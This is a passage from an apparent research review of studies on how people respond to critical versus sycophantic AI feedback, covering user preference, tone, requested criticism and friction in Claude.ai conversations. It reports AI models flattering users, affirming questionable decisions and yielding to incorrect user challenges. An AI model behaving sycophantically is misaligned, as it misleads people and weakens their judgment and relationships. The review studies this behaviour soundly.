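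But friction could still have a worthwhile benefit. Compared with the default, the objective version plausibly made the final score anywhere from 0.13 points worse to 0.18 points better. A 0.18-point improvement would matter, because the average gain across all groups was only 0.30.

The task also gave a critical reviewer few chances to be useful. Nearly two-thirds of the writers described their English writing as advanced, and an email complaining about headphones is unlikely to contain a serious error. All four versions of the reviewer were told to identify problems without rewriting the email, so even the flattering ones probably offered some criticism. The experiment therefore compared blunter with gentler feedback, and it had no group that revised without feedback.

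The differences may also be small because criticism helps only if the writer uses it. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025), people wrote notes on social media posts, received AI feedback that argued against their notes, and then revised them. One participant kept the same position but worked some of the feedback into the note, and Democratic and Republican raters scored the revised version higher. Another ignored the feedback, and the revised note got poor ratings. Across the study, people who engaged more with the feedback tended to write better-rated notes, but they chose how much to engage, so part of the difference may be that more careful writers engaged more.

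### Choosing an AI that agrees

Ratings don't show which assistant people would pick if they could compare several. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (May 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues gave 500 people this choice. Each person briefly discussed a personal situation with each of three AIs. A sycophantic one affirmed their views, a neutral one gave several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging one questioned their views and offered counterarguments. All three ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone, and people didn't know which was which.

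When asked which of three AIs they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one. The study's test statistic implies that the other two received 25.0% and 20.4%, but we can't tell from it which share belonged to the challenging AI. So either about a fifth or a quarter of participants preferred the challenging AI.

People who chose the sycophantic AI were more likely than those who chose the challenging AI to say that their AI understood them best and that it was easiest to talk to, but not significantly more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

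Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users pick a style is unlikely to reduce sycophancy much. That seems right for personal advice, but their result also means that a sizable minority will choose to be challenged even when a more agreeable assistant is available.

The researchers also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people. Those who used an AI were assigned one of the three styles and had 12 conversations with it about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics that involved questionable decisions, where approval could do harm.

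Compared with the sycophantic group, people who talked to the challenging AI felt less understood, found the conversations less helpful and felt less good afterward. They were also less certain of their views and less inclined to follow the advice. Yet in a separate analysis, the sycophantic AI's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of other people than the other two AIs' advice.

The less pleasant conversations did not measurably worsen emotional well-being over the three weeks. The only sign of harm to people's social lives was that users of the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their real-world interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7).

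### Being told you are wrong

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how people reacted to much stronger disagreement. Their preprint reported two experiments with 1,604 people. In March 2026, *Science* published an expanded version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) with a third experiment and 2,405 people in total. The main results of the first two experiments stayed the same.

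In one experiment, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. One version of the model treated their actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit.

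The table shows how many more points people gave the agreeing AI, on scales with a maximum of 7.

| | Imagined conflict, varied tone | Imagined conflict, varied source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Trust in its ability | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

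In the first and last experiments, people were about 13% more likely to say they would use the agreeing AI again. Still, every difference in the table is less than one point, even though the other AI told people they had behaved badly. A reviewer that questions a paragraph would probably provoke a milder reaction.

It is hard to tell how much milder, because none of the experiments had a neutral version. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies and found that people often took them as approval.

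The unpopular replies still had an effect. After the live chat, people who had talked to the agreeing version considered themselves 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the disagreeing one, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a disagreeing reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one. The equivalent for a reviewer would be an author correcting a mistake despite resenting the comment that pointed it out.

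A disagreeing AI may also look biased. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) reports three experiments in which people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. In the choice experiment, many people who preferred the challenging AI valued its objectivity, but they were a self-selected minority. An author who doesn't share their preference may dismiss a correct objection as bias.

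### Tone and content

Developers would have an easier job if people objected only to an AI's tone when it disagrees, and not to the disagreement itself. Naveed and Fain's study can't separate the two, because its objective version was both more critical and less warm. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues is more useful because it varied them separately. They wrote agreeing and disagreeing replies to the same conflicts, each in both a neutral, machine-like style and the style of a close friend.

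A friendly style did not significantly change how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. It also had no significant effect on ratings of quality or willingness to return. The one exception was trust in the AI's integrity. Replies that agreed with people earned more of this trust than replies that disagreed, but the gap was smaller when the replies were friendly. A friendly style may therefore help a critic seem well-intentioned, but it won't make people like disagreement as much as agreement.

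Tone mattered more when the criticism was about everyday habits. In *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), 158 people imagined telling a chatbot about a plan, such as watering the garden with a hose. The chatbot replied in one of three styles. The direct version told them to use a watering can instead of a hose, while the polite version suggested an alternative. The third pretended to let its disapproval slip, then corrected itself.

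Direct replies produced more *reactance*, the resistance people feel when something seems to threaten their freedom to choose, and made people less willing to change their plans. Polite replies were generally the most persuasive, but people found them dull. Hesitant replies were less persuasive than polite ones, but more surprising and amusing.

This doesn't quite isolate the effect of tone, because the polite replies also left out that the plan was wrong, which an author needs to know. A review that only suggests "perhaps" looking at the sample size again may be pleasant to read but leave the author unaware that the statistical test is invalid.

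In an earlier study by Carpenter and Pascual, cited by Cox and colleagues, people found a direct request less threatening, and were more likely to comply, when it ended with a reminder that they were free to refuse. The study was about requests, not criticism, but a reviewer could do the same by naming the fault plainly and leaving the decision to the author.

### Requested and unrequested criticism

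Most of these people wanted to talk through an opinion or a personal problem, and Cox and colleagues' participants had only mentioned a plan. An author who submits a draft for review has asked for criticism, which ought to make the criticism easier to accept.

Unrequested comments can be unwelcome even when they are kind. *Who Gets to Interpret the Workout?* (2026) studied reactions to Athlete Intelligence, an AI feature that comments on people's exercise. Its praise soon seemed predictable and empty, and some users felt that it intruded, uninvited, on a private moment. People may therefore resist AI criticism partly because they did not ask for it.

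A comment can also feel unrequested because of its timing. In *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), one peer reviewer complained that the AI was "like a critic" because it objected to the explanation after the draft was finished. Other reviewers rejected the idea that an AI should second-guess their judgment. But a consistent complaint, which more tactful delivery would not have addressed, was that the suggestions were too general, such as a request to add more references.

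People seem to react more favorably where they expect criticism. Authors at AAAI-26 rated their AI reviews well on many points, and programmers at OpenAI reacted positively to most comments from the company's AI code reviewer. These reviewers also had something specific to check, so the quality of their comments may explain the better reception as much as the setting does.

Naveed and Fain report user ratings only for the policy discussions. Ratings from the email experiment could have provided a direct comparison, because its participants did request feedback. Blunter feedback didn't significantly improve the emails, but the paper doesn't report whether the writers minded it.

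None of these studies randomly assigned people to request criticism or to receive the same criticism unasked, so any estimate of how much asking for criticism affects people's acceptance of it is a guess. Authors probably tolerate more disagreement than people seeking personal advice, but a request for feedback can also be a request for reassurance. Even design students who could steer an AI critic often used the controls to protect their ideas from it.

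### Dislike and continued use

People may keep using a reviewer they rate poorly, just as they may keep training with a demanding coach they dislike. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment in which an impolite robot made people exercise harder than a polite one did.

Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would use the AI again, but didn't observe whether they did. The differences were smaller where researchers recorded behavior. In the three-week study, about 84% of people with an AI completed all 12 conversations, and dropout did not differ significantly between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions. People in the policy discussions also exchanged about as many messages with the objective version (3.57 per discussion) as with the default (3.38).

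Payment probably explains much of this persistence. The three-week study paid a bonus for completing every session, and the policy study required people to finish their conversations. An author working alone has no such reason to continue. These results show that people can tolerate a challenging AI for a few weeks, but they don't show whether people would choose to use one.

People can also keep a tool switched on but ignore its feedback. One of the peer reviewers admitted to reading the AI's feedback but disregarding it. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), a feature that commented on people's posts helped them reflect more deeply, but some found it exhausting. A developer who measures only how many people keep the reviewer switched on could miss both problems.

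### Friction in ordinary conversations

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) examines what happens outside experiments, using 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. An AI system labeled the conversations so that the researchers didn't have to read them.

It found friction in 49.7% of the conversations, but it defined friction much more broadly than reviewer design does, as anything that slows the user down, including vague requests, misunderstandings and false answers. Of the conversations with friction, the problem came from the model in 38.6% and from the user in 19.4%. In the other 42.0%, problems from both made each other worse, usually because an incomplete request led the model to misunderstand. Almost none of the friction was a deliberate challenge to the user's work.

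Shao and colleagues call friction productive when it leads to clarification, refinement or learning. In a third of the topics, friction was frequent and a high share of it was productive. These topics, which included software debugging, legal drafting and brand identity development, accounted for 40.8% of the consequential or high-stakes tasks. In such work, a misunderstanding can reveal a requirement the user had not thought to mention.

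People also put more effort into important tasks. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for trivial tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and the share in which people used the AI's output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. This suggests that authors may accept more questions about a contract than about a casual email. It doesn't show that adding questions would improve either document, because difficult tasks take longer and cause more misunderstandings anyway.

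Conversations in which users challenged the model's reasoning ended productively 81.5% of the time, the highest rate for any type of user response. The rate was 76.8% when users corrected a factual error, and lower when they only reworded their request. But in these conversations the user was challenging the AI, whereas a challenging reviewer is an AI that challenges the user. People who argue with a model may also know the subject better, which would help them get a good result anyway.

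The researchers refined each label on just ten conversations. The label for productive friction describes how a conversation went, not whether the finished work was correct, so if a user challenged a correct answer and the model politely gave way, the exchange could look like a successful clarification.
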